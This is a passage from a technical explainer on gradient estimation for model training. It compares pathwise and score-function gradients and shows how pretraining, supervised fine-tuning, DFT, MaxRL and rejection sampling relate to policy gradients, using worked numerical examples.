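A steep cost raises the limit on the pathwise variance, however, and that variance can then exceed the score-function variance. For example, suppose the cost is $\cos(kx)$, with $x$ drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The cost always lies between $-1$ and 1, but its slope reaches $k$. At $k = 5$ the pathwise variance is about 12.5 and the score-function variance about 0.5, because the cost stays small while its slope is large and often changes sign.

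As the noise scale $\sigma$ shrinks, $x = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$ becomes nearly deterministic and the pathwise gradient turns into ordinary backpropagation, while the score of the same Gaussian, $\epsilon/\sigma$, grows without limit. The score-function method learns only by comparing the results of different attempts, so the attempts must differ.

### Jumps, near-jumps and chaos

Suppose the reward is 1 when $x$ is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, with $x = \theta + \epsilon$. Raising $\theta$ increases the success rate, by about 0.4 per unit at $\theta = 0$. But the reward, like the output of a pass-or-fail checker, is flat on both sides of the step. Its slope is zero at every sampled point, so the pathwise estimate is zero for any number of samples. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, point out that the estimate's measured variance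 is also zero, so a wrong answer looks perfectly precise. The score-function estimate gives the correct 0.4 on average, because it uses the reward's values on both sides of the step.

Smoothing the step into a ramp makes the method valid in theory, but a narrow ramp may not help in practice. If the reward climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01, about 0.4% of samples land on the ramp, where the slope is 100, and the rest have slope zero. The expected slope is the correct 0.4, but a batch of 100 samples has a 67% chance of missing the ramp and giving an estimate of zero with no visible variance. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". It matters in robotics because simulators often replace the sudden onset of friction or contact with a steep but continuous approximation, and more realistic approximations are steeper.

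In their simulations, the error could make training fail as well as slow it down. One task was to throw a ball so that it transferred as much angular momentum as possible to a pivoting bar. Training with the pathwise gradient led to throws that missed the bar, and it could not recover. Training with the score-function gradient kept the throws a safe distance from the edge, because some of the noisy samples had already missed. In another task, one block pushed a second towards a target through a simulated spring. The pathwise gradient outperformed the score-function gradient when the spring was soft, but did worse when it was a hundred times stiffer.

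Long chains of steps cause a different problem, even when every step is smooth. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, explain it with the chain rule. If state $s_i$ follows from state $s_{i-1}$, the derivative of a late loss contains the product

$$\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial s_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial s_{t-1}}{\partial s_{t-2}}\cdots\frac{\partial s_{k+1}}{\partial s_k}$$

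If each factor were 1.1, a hundred steps would multiply the slope by almost 14,000, and if each were 0.9, they would multiply it by about 0.00003. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences at the start grow into large ones, the product explodes. Metz and colleagues differentiated through a simulation of a four-legged robot called Ant and found that the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. The average loss stayed smooth, so its gradient was well behaved, but the slopes of the individual runs were useless as estimates of that gradient. They saw similar explosions when they trained a learned optimiser and when they simulated the packing of disks in a box.

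A black-box estimate of the same gradient can be more accurate in such cases, since it uses only the losses, which remain bounded. Suh and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance of the score-function estimate that grows in proportion to the number of steps and doesn't depend on how steep the dynamics are. On a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system, the pathwise variance overtook the score-function variance as the simulation lengthened. *PIPPS* (2019) had already described this "curse of chaos" and suggested, without testing the idea, that very deep or recurrent neural networks might suffer from it, with training degenerating into a random walk. The paper also argues that clipping large gradients prevents large steps but doesn't solve the problem if the gradient's direction has become random.

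Developers who can compute both estimates can mix them. The usual rule gives the pathwise estimate the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{V_{\text{score}}}{V_{\text{score}} + V_{\text{path}}}$$

where each $V$ is a measured variance, and gives the rest to the score-function estimate. In the ten-coordinate example, with a baseline, the pathwise weight would be $72/76$, or about 0.95. At a step or a narrow ramp the rule fails badly, because a measured pathwise variance of zero gives all the weight to the wrong estimate. Suh and colleagues therefore cap the pathwise weight when the two estimates disagree by more than a set tolerance.

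Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and confirmed that empirical bias occurs in tasks built around collisions and friction. They also found the cap hard to use, because the right tolerance ranged from 0.005 in one task to 100 million in another. Their own test compares the variation in the reward to the variation in its slope. If the rewards differ widely while the slopes hardly differ, the samples have probably straddled a jump, and the software switches to the score-function gradient. The same setting of this test worked on all the tasks.

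Their results on more standard robot tasks suggest that jumps are not always the main difficulty. They trained simulated walking and hopping robots with contact 10 and 50 times stiffer than in earlier work. Simple variance weighting, computed separately for each time step and control input, did best on both robots without any test for jumps. On the walking robot, each estimator performed poorly on its own. On the hopping robot, the score-function gradient alone beat the pathwise gradient alone. The evidence comes from a few simulated robots, but it suggests that the practical obstacle in these tasks was variance, which mixing the estimators can reduce, rather than hidden bias.

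### Why sampled tokens block the path

A language model's output changes in jumps because each token is a discrete choice. The model in the earlier example answers A, B or C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The software can draw an answer from a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, choosing A below 0.7, B from 0.7 to 0.9 and C above that. The answer is then a fixed function of the parameters and outside noise, as the pathwise method requires. But if $u$ is 0.5, the answer is A, and it stays A when a small change in the logits moves the boundaries to 0.69 and 0.89. The derivative of the output is zero for almost every $u$, so the pathwise estimate is zero, although the true gradient in that example was $(-0.07, -0.02, 0.09)$.

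Schulman and colleagues describe a sampled variable like this as one that "blocks" the path from the parameters to the cost. A smooth reward after the token does not remove the block, which is why a differentiable reward model is not enough by itself to permit a pathwise update. The score-function gradient has no such difficulty, because it differentiates the probabilities instead. (Pretraining avoids the obstacle in another way, by not sampling from the model at all.)

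One way round the block is to replace the token with something continuous. The most common version starts from an exact method of sampling. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on training small controllers with a limited memory, sets it out briefly: add independent noise $g_i$ from a Gumbel distribution to each logit $z_i$ and choose the option with the largest total. This "argmax" selects each option with exactly its softmax probability. But small changes in the logits rarely change the winner, so the path is still blocked. Gumbel-softmax replaces the argmax with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

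$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\big((z + g)/\tau\big)$$

The result is a mixture of all the options, with a derivative for every logit. Suppose the noise values for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.9, and A has the largest total, so exact sampling would return A. At $\tau = 1$ the mixture is 46% A, 18% B and 36% C. At $\tau = 0.1$ it is 92% A and 8% C, with almost no B. As the temperature approaches zero, the mixture becomes a single exact choice, and as the temperature grows, the mixture becomes uniform, whatever the probabilities were (*Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization*, 2026).

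The mixture introduces a bias because the reward of an average is generally not the average of the rewards. Suppose two equally likely tokens are represented by $-1$ and $+1$, and the reward is the square of the representation. Each token has a reward of 1, but an even mixture of them is 0 and has a reward of 0. Such errors can accumulate. According to the same 2026 paper on discrete simulation, replacing each reaction in a system with a weighted average of all possible ones throughout a run fundamentally changes the dynamics.

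Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but brings back the narrow ramp. The slope of C's share with respect to its own logit is $y_C(1-y_C)/\tau$. In the example, the slope is 0.23 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.73 at $\tau = 0.1$, but practically zero at $\tau = 0.01$, because A's share is then almost 1. If A and C had been nearly tied, the slope at $\tau = 0.01$ would have been about 25. At low temperatures, most samples therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient and a few contribute a great deal, which raises the variance.

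Developers often begin with a high temperature and lower it during training. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports that lowering it too quickly severely damaged performance, while lowering it gradually worked reliably. The paper's system learns its own discrete programming language. Removing Gumbel-softmax from the part that runs the programs cut the system's success on new combinations of operations to 5%, and removing it from the part that writes them cut performance from 97% to 76%. So the relaxation can be well worth using despite its bias when every step after the discrete choice is differentiable.

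Another compromise is the straight-through estimator, which uses the real, discrete token on the forward pass and the derivative of a smooth approximation on the backward pass. The reward is then computed on a real output, but the gradient is that of a slightly different function. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), which studies image generators that produce hundreds of tokens in one step, calls the straight-through form of Gumbel-softmax biased and noisy, and finds the variance of REINFORCE prohibitive for outputs of that size. Its method instead feeds the next network a "soft embedding", the average of the tokens' numerical representations weighted by their probabilities. The paper argues that this suits one-step generators because they usually put nearly all the probability on one token, so the average is close to that token's representation.

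An update can use continuous tokens without being pathwise. Several recent methods let a language model reason in mixtures of tokens but still train it with a score-function gradient. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds Gaussian noise to each mixture $h$, which gives the noisy mixture $\tilde{h}$ a log-probability of $-\lVert \tilde{h} - h \rVert^2 / (2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. The software can then compute a score vector and multiply it by the reward, as REINFORCE does with discrete tokens.

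*SofT-GRPO* (2025) draws its mixtures with Gumbel-softmax, which was invented to make pathwise gradients possible, but treats the noise as the action being rewarded. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) explains that the software stores the noisy values from each rollout and makes them more likely if the final answer earned more reward. The answer consists of ordinary tokens, which the update handles as in standard GRPO. A correct answer still earns its reward in one jump, so there would be no slope to send back through the mixtures, although they could carry one.

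### How far an exact method for discrete variables can go

In *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, He and Wu (2026) prove that no formula of the form $w(Z)\,f'(Z)$ can give an exact pathwise gradient for every smooth function $f$ without softening the discrete variable $Z$. Here $f'(Z)$ is the slope of the function at the sampled value, and $w(Z)$ is a weight that may depend on that value.

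One function is enough for the proof. Let $Z$ be a count, such as the number of calls arriving in an hour, and let $f$ be a smooth bump that equals 1 at zero, is flat there, and falls to 0 before $Z$ reaches 1. The slope of $f$ is zero at every whole number, so the estimate is zero whatever the weights. But the average of $f$ is the probability that no calls arrive, which depends on the parameters. If $Z$ has a Poisson distribution (the usual model of such counts) with mean $\lambda = 1$, the true slope of this average with respect to $\log\lambda$ is about $-0.37$.

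He and Wu respond by asking for less. Their method, Fini, requires the estimate to be exact only for polynomials up to a chosen degree. Many weights satisfy this, and they choose the one with the smallest mean square, which also has the smallest variance. For a Poisson count and degree 2, the weight is

$$w(Z) = \frac{Z + \lambda}{2}$$

For the function $Z^2$ with $\lambda = 1$, this gives the correct average of 3. For $Z^3$, which lies just beyond the guarantee, it gives 10.5 instead of 10. The method should therefore do well when the rest of the model resembles a low-degree polynomial over the range of likely counts, as He and Wu expect of many smooth networks. The sample remains an actual count, and there is no temperature to tune. Raising the degree doesn't always help, because the variance of the degree-4 weight for a Poisson count grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

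In a model with a quadratic cost, where the degree-2 version is exact, its gradient errors had about a fifth of the spread of those from a tuned method designed for Poisson variables. On a synthetic model of nerve-cell activity, it matched the Poisson method and reached a better training objective than Gumbel-softmax or the score-function gradient.

He and Wu tested Fini on counts, not on the tokens of a language model. A polynomial in the count makes sense because counts have an order, but the number assigned to a word in a vocabulary is arbitrary. For unordered categories, their degree-2 estimator coincides with a recent member of the straight-through family. It still requires the slope of whatever follows the sampled choice, and a program that runs unit tests doesn't provide one.

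## The gradient that pretraining uses

Pretraining does not sample from the model, so its loss can be differentiated directly. Strictly speaking, the resulting gradient is neither a pathwise nor a score-function gradient, although it consists of the same score vectors that REINFORCE uses. Writers often call it pathwise because it comes from backpropagating a differentiable loss.

### The target minus the prediction

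Suppose the token that actually came next is $c$. Written in terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first term has slope $-1$ for the logit of $c$ and 0 for every other logit. The second has slope $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ for logit $k$, which is the predicted probability $p_k$. Together they give

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = c]$$

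Gradient descent moves against the slope, so each logit changes in proportion to $\mathbf{1}[k=c] - p_k$. Across all tokens, this is the one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else, minus the predicted probabilities.

In the three-answer example, the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and C is correct. The update is

$$(0, 0, 1) - (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (-0.7, -0.2, 0.9)$$

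times the step size. The logits move this way every time training reaches the example, whatever the model would have answered. One step of size 1 raises the probability of C from 0.1 to about 0.32.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each position in a document gives 50,000 slopes of the loss, one for each logit. Backpropagation uses these to compute the slopes for the parameters. The more probability a wrong token had, the further its logit falls. The correction shrinks as the model improves. Once the correct token has a probability of 0.99, its logit rises by only 0.01 times the step size.

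A corpus can continue the same text in different ways, and the loss then trains the model to match how often each continuation occurs. For the coin that landed heads 17 times in 20, if a logit determines the probability of heads $p$, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to that logit is $17 - 20p$, the observed number of heads minus the expected number. The slope reaches zero at $p = 0.85$. Similarly, if the corpus continues a passage with C 60% of the time and with A 40% of the time, the average update to the logits of A, B and C starts at $(0.4, 0, 0.6) - (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (-0.3, -0.2, 0.5)$ and reaches zero when the predictions match those frequencies. A reward of 1 for matching the corpus would instead train the model to always write C, because that maximizes the expected reward, $0.6\,p_C + 0.4\,p_A$.

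### The probability and its logarithm

The score-function gradient for the original question, where C is always right, averages $(-0.07, -0.02, 0.09)$. It points in the same direction as the cross-entropy update but has a tenth of the length. The expected reward is the probability of success, $p$, while minus the cross-entropy loss is its logarithm, and

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

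At $p = 0.1$ the factor is 10, and at $p = 0.001$ it is 1,000. This greatly affects how long training takes to improve from a poor start. If a question has two possible answers and two logits, and training follows the exact average gradient in very small steps, maximising expected reward takes about four times as long as minimising cross-entropy to raise the success rate from 10% to 50%. Starting from 0.1%, it takes about 130 times as long, even with sampling noise left out. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) uses the same identity to argue that REINFORCE concentrates probability on outputs the model already favours and neglects good outputs that have low probability.

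### Why it is neither classic estimator

Both classic estimators exist to solve one problem: the parameters affect the distribution that the samples come from. In pretraining they don't. If $q$ is the distribution of text in the corpus, then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[-\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

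The derivative moves inside the average because $\theta$ does not appear in $q$, so computing the gradient requires neither the log-derivative identity nor separating noise from parameters. The logarithm in the gradient comes from the loss.

Pretraining uses ordinary backpropagation. The loss is differentiable with respect to the predicted probabilities, which the network computes without random sampling. This is not a pathwise gradient, which needs a sampled output that changes with the parameters, because the tokens in the corpus are fixed.

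The resemblance to the score-function gradient is closer. The update for one document is the document's score vector, just as if a rollout had earned a reward of 1. But the world chose this output, and that changes the average completely. When the model draws the answers and each earns 1, the score vectors of A, B and C cancel to zero. When the world supplies C every time, they average $(-0.7, -0.2, 0.9)$. A constant reward for the model's own outputs therefore provides no information, while a constant weight on human text can teach a model a language, because the information lies in the choice of text. (Pretraining still has noise, since each step uses a random batch of documents, but the noise does not come from the model's own guesses.)

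### Supervised fine-tuning written as a policy gradient

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so the same analysis applies. Several recent papers nevertheless present it as a special case of RL. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the score vector of the demonstrated response $y^*$ and rewrite it as an average over the model's own outputs:

$$s(y^*) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{m(y)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,s(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\frac{m(y)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,s(y)\right]$$

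Here $s(y)$ is the score vector of output $y$, and $m(y)$ is 1 if the output reproduces the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. Every term of the sum is zero except the one for $y^*$, where the two probabilities cancel. The right-hand side has the form of a policy gradient, the usual RL name for the score-function gradient of expected reward, with reward $m(y)$ weighted by the inverse of the output's probability. In the three-answer example, the model draws C one time in ten, so the weight for C is 10. The sampled update is therefore $(-7, -2, 9)$ one time in ten and zero otherwise, and its average is the SFT update.

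*GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT more simply, as a policy gradient with a fixed dataset and an advantage fixed at 1. The paper adds PPO's clipping to SFT, but states that the resulting method is still not a policy-gradient RL method.

Raising the log-likelihood also raises a lower bound on the expected reward, because $\log p$ is never greater than $p - 1$, so the success probability $p$ is always at least $1 + \log p$. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) prove a more general bound of this kind in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The bound can be too low to be useful. At $p = 0.1$ it is about $-1.3$, and any probability is already at least 0.

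*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. If a penalty discourages drift from the base model, every policy is optimal for some reward. The paper shows that SFT can be read as a search for the reward under which the demonstrations are optimal, with that reward inferred from the demonstrations rather than supplied.

These derivations correctly show that SFT and REINFORCE use the same kind of score vector but weight it differently and get the output from different sources. They also suggest new methods, since a developer can change the weight while keeping the rest. But the "reward" in Wu and colleagues' formula already contains the right answer. Writing the function $m(y)$ requires $y^*$, and a developer who has $y^*$ can compute the score vector of $y^*$ directly, without a rollout.

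A learner that could only query this reward would have to find $y^*$ by trial. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) describe sampling from the model until the labelled output appears, then updating towards it. They acknowledge that this way of implementing supervised learning is "not very practical". The example would need ten samples on average, and a 100-token response with each token at a probability of one half would need about $10^{30}$. The rewards in actual RL fine-tuning are easier to find because many outputs earn them, such as any derivation that ends in the right answer.

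The formula of Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, makes it easy to see where the answer enters. They combine expected reward with a penalty for departing from the demonstrators' distribution $\pi_\beta$. The gradient has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\beta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

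where $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model supplies the outputs in the RL term and the demonstrators supply them in the SFT term. Lv and colleagues then merge the two into a single "advantage", $r + \mu\,\pi_\beta/\pi_\theta$. The demonstrators haven't disappeared, because computing this advantage for a rollout requires the probability that they would have written it.

### Taking the inverse probability out of SFT

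Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's tendency to memorise its examples to the inverse probability, which becomes very large when the model gives a demonstration a low probability. Gan and colleagues call the result "gradient explosion". But the large weight appears only in the rewritten formula, where the small chance of sampling the demonstration cancels it. In the update that SFT computes for a token, no logit moves by more than the step size, however unlikely the token was. SFT still pushes much harder towards unlikely tokens than expected-reward training does.

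Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability of that token and treats the multiplier as a constant. In the example, this gives $0.1 \times (-0.7, -0.2, 0.9) = (-0.07, -0.02, 0.09)$, which is the average expected-reward update, computed without sampling. For a one-token answer, DFT is therefore exact gradient ascent on the probability of success.

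For longer responses, the method instead maximises the sum of the individual tokens' probabilities, each given the demonstrator's preceding text. Weighting by the probability of the whole response would be closer to expected reward, but a 100-token response in which each token has probability 0.9 has a probability of only about 0.00003. When Wu and colleagues tried this weighting, training barely changed the model.

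The main experiment trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from the NuminaMath-CoT dataset. Each score is an average percentage over five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Before training | After SFT | After DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
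| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

SFT sometimes made the model worse. On Olympiad Bench, a set of competition problems, it lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 15.88 to 12.63, while DFT raised it to 27.08. In another test, the same model was trained on its own correct answers. DFT on those answers averaged 35.43, compared with 23.97 for plain SFT on them and 32.00 for GRPO.

Part of the gain may come from more concentrated predictions. Wu and colleagues tested at a sampling temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so stray tokens can easily spoil a long solution. They found that DFT pushes some token probabilities towards the top of the range and others towards the bottom, whereas SFT mainly raises the low ones. Many of the tokens with the lowest probabilities were punctuation or words such as "the" and "let", which matter little to a solution.

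Later comparisons support DFT's advantage in mathematics, but it is not always large. When Gan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same dataset, DFT scored 64.35 on the MATH benchmark and SFT scored 60.66. On Minerva Math, SFT scored slightly higher than DFT, 23.99 to 23.75, whereas Wu and colleagues had found 13.04 for SFT and 20.94 for DFT. Even before fine-tuning, the model scored higher in Gan and colleagues' tests than in Wu and colleagues', so differences in testing procedures probably explain some of the gap.

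DFT does worse when the model has to learn something it does not already know. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries, Wu and colleagues report that SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. The model gives an unfamiliar fact a low probability, so DFT gives that fact a low weight. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports similar results for LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions. With 10,000 examples, SFT raised the average score from 31.38 to 33.37, while DFT lowered it to 29.19. With 100,000 examples, DFT scored higher than SFT, 38.06 to 35.71.

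Zhu, Su and colleagues attribute the instability to a feedback loop in which examples the model already gives high probability get the most weight, which raises their probability further. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model raised the 10,000-example score to 42.03. GFT addresses the instability by applying the DFT weight only to tokens below a probability threshold. It also replaces the single demonstration with a group of responses from experts, a stronger model and the model being trained, and computes advantages within the group.

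### Bringing reinforcement learning closer to likelihood

If multiplying by $p$ turns the likelihood gradient into the expected-reward gradient, dividing by $p$ should do the reverse. The difficulty is that in RL nobody knows $p$ exactly. Davis and Recht show that common RL methods for right-or-wrong rewards already make corrections of this sort. Each maximises some increasing function of the success probability, and for training on correct rollouts alone that function is approximately the logarithm. This follows from the identity

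$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, y \text{ is correct}\big]$$

which holds even when many different outputs are correct. The likelihood gradient is the average score vector of the model's own successes.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a method called MaxRL on this identity. REINFORCE adds up the score vectors of the correct rollouts and divides by the total number of rollouts. MaxRL divides by the number of correct rollouts instead, and makes no update if there are none. In the three-answer example, a group of eight rollouts gives exactly the cross-entropy update 57% of the time and no update otherwise. A group of 64 gives the cross-entropy update 99.9% of the time.

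The general result comes from the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

in which $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ rollouts all fail. Expected-reward training corresponds to the first term alone. Tajwar and colleagues prove that MaxRL with $N$ rollouts follows, on average, the gradient of the first $N$ terms. Extra rollouts in REINFORCE only reduce noise, while in MaxRL they also change the objective. (The working version subtracts a baseline, which leaves $N-1$ terms.)

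Each method's average gradient is the gradient of $p$ times a weight that depends on $p$:

| Method | Weight | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| MaxRL, 16 rollouts | $(1-(1-p)^{16})/p$ | 14.9 | 8.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Maximum likelihood | $1/p$ | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

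Tajwar and colleagues tested the idea by training a standard network, ResNet-50, to classify ImageNet photographs, a task where exact cross-entropy training is also possible. In the RL versions, the network guessed a class and received a reward of 1 if the guess matched the label. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with many guesses per image, because it started from a very low success rate. MaxRL used the same sparse successes and, with enough guesses, closely tracked cross-entropy training. The network and labels were the same throughout, so REINFORCE failed here because of its objective and how it used the feedback, not because the model lacked capacity.

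MaxRL also worked where no exact likelihood is available. Tajwar and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics prompts. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. Assuming a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same chance of producing at least one. A small model trained repeatedly on the same school mathematics problems improved more slowly with MaxRL at first, and MaxRL overtook GRPO only after about 30 passes through the data.

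Tajwar and colleagues call maximum likelihood the principled objective for such tasks. Davis and Recht had earlier seen no reason to prefer any rescaling of $p$ to $p$ itself. They point out that, with a single question, every increasing function of $p$ reaches its maximum at the same point, and a flexible enough model could reach that point on all questions at once. They also note that the logarithm is not a true maximum-likelihood objective when a question has several correct answers. The experiments suggest that the choice of objective matters in practice, but they do not refute Davis and Recht's argument, because they concern limited models and finite training, where the weighting determines which questions improve first.

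Other work in 2026 has continued in this direction. *RL2ML* (2026) studies further objectives between expected reward and maximum likelihood for a finite number of rollouts. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers a model that can succeed, fall back on a safer response, or make an error. Giving the fallback an intermediate reward ranks the outcomes correctly, but the expected reward can still be hard to optimise. The paper instead maximises

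$$(1-c)\log p_{\text{success}} + c\,\log(1 - p_{\text{error}})$$

where $c$ sets how much avoiding errors matters. The logarithms strengthen the gradient when either success or the avoidance of error becomes very unlikely.

Like plain REINFORCE, MaxRL still cannot learn from a question until one of its rollouts succeeds.

### Evaluative and instructive feedback

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the underlying difference without mentioning gradients. Purely evaluative feedback depends entirely on the action the learner took. It scores that action without showing whether another would have scored higher or lower. Purely instructive feedback identifies the correct action, whatever the learner did.

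In the three-answer example, if the model answers A or B, the evaluative feedback is "0" for that answer and the instructive feedback is "C". Pretraining and SFT use instructive feedback in this sense, and RL with a checker uses evaluative feedback. The Gureckis Lab's *intro to rl* compares evaluative feedback to a course grade, which depends on the quality of a student's work but doesn't show how to answer any question. Barto wrote in a 1995 book chapter that a learner with only evaluative feedback must try alternatives, compare their evaluations, and have some way to select the better ones.

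Confusion between learning from reward and learning from labelled examples is older than language models. Around 1960, the neural-network pioneers Frank Rosenblatt, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff used the language of reward and punishment to describe systems that learned from labelled examples. In 1973, Widrow and two colleagues modified one of these systems' learning rules so that it could learn from success and failure alone. They called this "learning with a critic", as opposed to learning with a teacher.

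A pathwise gradient falls between an evaluation and an instruction. It depends on the output tried, as an evaluation does, because the slope is calculated at that output. It also shows which way to change the output, which makes it similar to an instruction, but it is only reliable for small changes and doesn't identify the best output.

Learning theory draws a parallel distinction and attaches numbers to it. In each round, a learner chooses one of $K$ options, each of which has a loss. Under full-information feedback, the learner then sees all $K$ losses. Under bandit feedback (named after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine), it sees only the loss of the option it chose. The usual measure of performance is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best single option in hindsight. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the best possible worst-case guarantees over $T$ rounds grow in proportion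 to

$$\sqrt{T \log K} \quad \text{with full information,} \qquad \sqrt{T K} \quad \text{with bandit feedback}$$

The number of rounds needed to bring the average regret per round below a fixed level is therefore proportional to $\log K$ with full feedback and to $K$ with bandit feedback. For 50,000 options, $\log K$ is about 11. These are worst-case figures for a learner that starts with no knowledge and treats the options as unrelated. A pretrained model usually gives most of its probability to a few tokens and generalises between similar contexts, so its disadvantage under bandit feedback is much smaller.

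Cross-entropy training provides full-information feedback, because the observed next token determines the loss for every possible set of predicted probabilities. A checker's reward for a single rollout is bandit feedback, which leaves the rewards of all other possible outputs unknown.

This comparison also explains the inverse probability in the rewritten SFT gradient. Bandit algorithms such as Exp3 estimate the missing losses by dividing the observed loss by the probability of choosing that option and counting the other losses as zero. The estimates are right on average but noisy. If a learner chooses C with probability 0.1 and C's reward is 1, the estimate of that reward is 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, with a variance of 9. The division compensates for information that a bandit learner never receives. SFT already has that information, and its gradient takes the rewritten form only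 if one treats the model as if it had to guess.

Instructive feedback sometimes gives only partial information about the reward. If exactly one answer is right, naming it also reveals that all the others are wrong. But a demonstration of a proof or an essay shows one good output without scoring any others. In the three-answer example, the cross-entropy update would lower B's logit by 0.2 times the step size even if B were almost as good as C, whereas a graded reward for B could show how good it was.

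## Methods that fall between the two

Pretraining and RL with a checker differ in both the source of the text and the feedback on it, and these can vary separately. In pretraining, the text comes from a corpus, and the loss corrects the probability of every possible next token. In RL with a checker, the model writes the text, and the update uses only a value for that text. A method can also use only a value for recorded text, or correct the probability of every possible next token in text the model wrote. Lv and colleagues likewise treat the source of the text and the advantage as separate choices in their general formula for post-training.

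| | Only a value for the output tried | A correction that also covers alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| **The model produced the output** | RL with a checker or reward model; fine-tuning on the model's own successes; distillation that scores only the sampled token | Distillation over the whole vocabulary; backpropagation from a reward |
| **A data source produced the output** | Direct preference optimisation; demonstrations weighted by a reward | Pretraining; SFT |

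Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities. In the right-hand column of the table, a correction can be a known target or a gradient. Some methods belong in a different cell from the one their name or code suggests.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own successes

In rejection sampling, the model generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model or checker picks the good ones, and ordinary SFT trains the model further on those. Lambert calls the version with a reward model the most basic RLHF technique.

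A black-box check determines which rollouts stay in the dataset before the loss is computed. The only loss in the training code is cross-entropy, but the first update on a fresh batch is a score-function update. If two of eight rollouts pass, cross-entropy averages their two score vectors, as MaxRL does. REINFORCE without a baseline divides the same sum by eight, so its step differs only in length.

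Later updates differ because developers usually make many passes over the saved text while the model moves away from the policy that generated it. The data stay fixed, as in SFT, and the loss trains the model to match their frequencies. Suppose the model in the three-answer example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and both B and C are correct. The rollouts that pass the filter will be about two-thirds B and one-third C, so training to the minimum of the loss gives probabilities of 0, 2/3 and 1/3. The filter removes the wrong answer and keeps the model's original 2:1 ratio between the correct ones.

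This method discards the failures, so nothing directly lowers the probability of a particular bad answer. It also leaves nothing to train on when every rollout fails. A developer who keeps the best response regardless of quality avoids an empty dataset, but may train the model to imitate poor responses.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes similar methods for image generators. Some generate images once with the pretrained model, then discard those with low rewards or give them less weight. Another generates new images over several rounds of training, and Clark and colleagues regard this as a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

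### On-policy distillation

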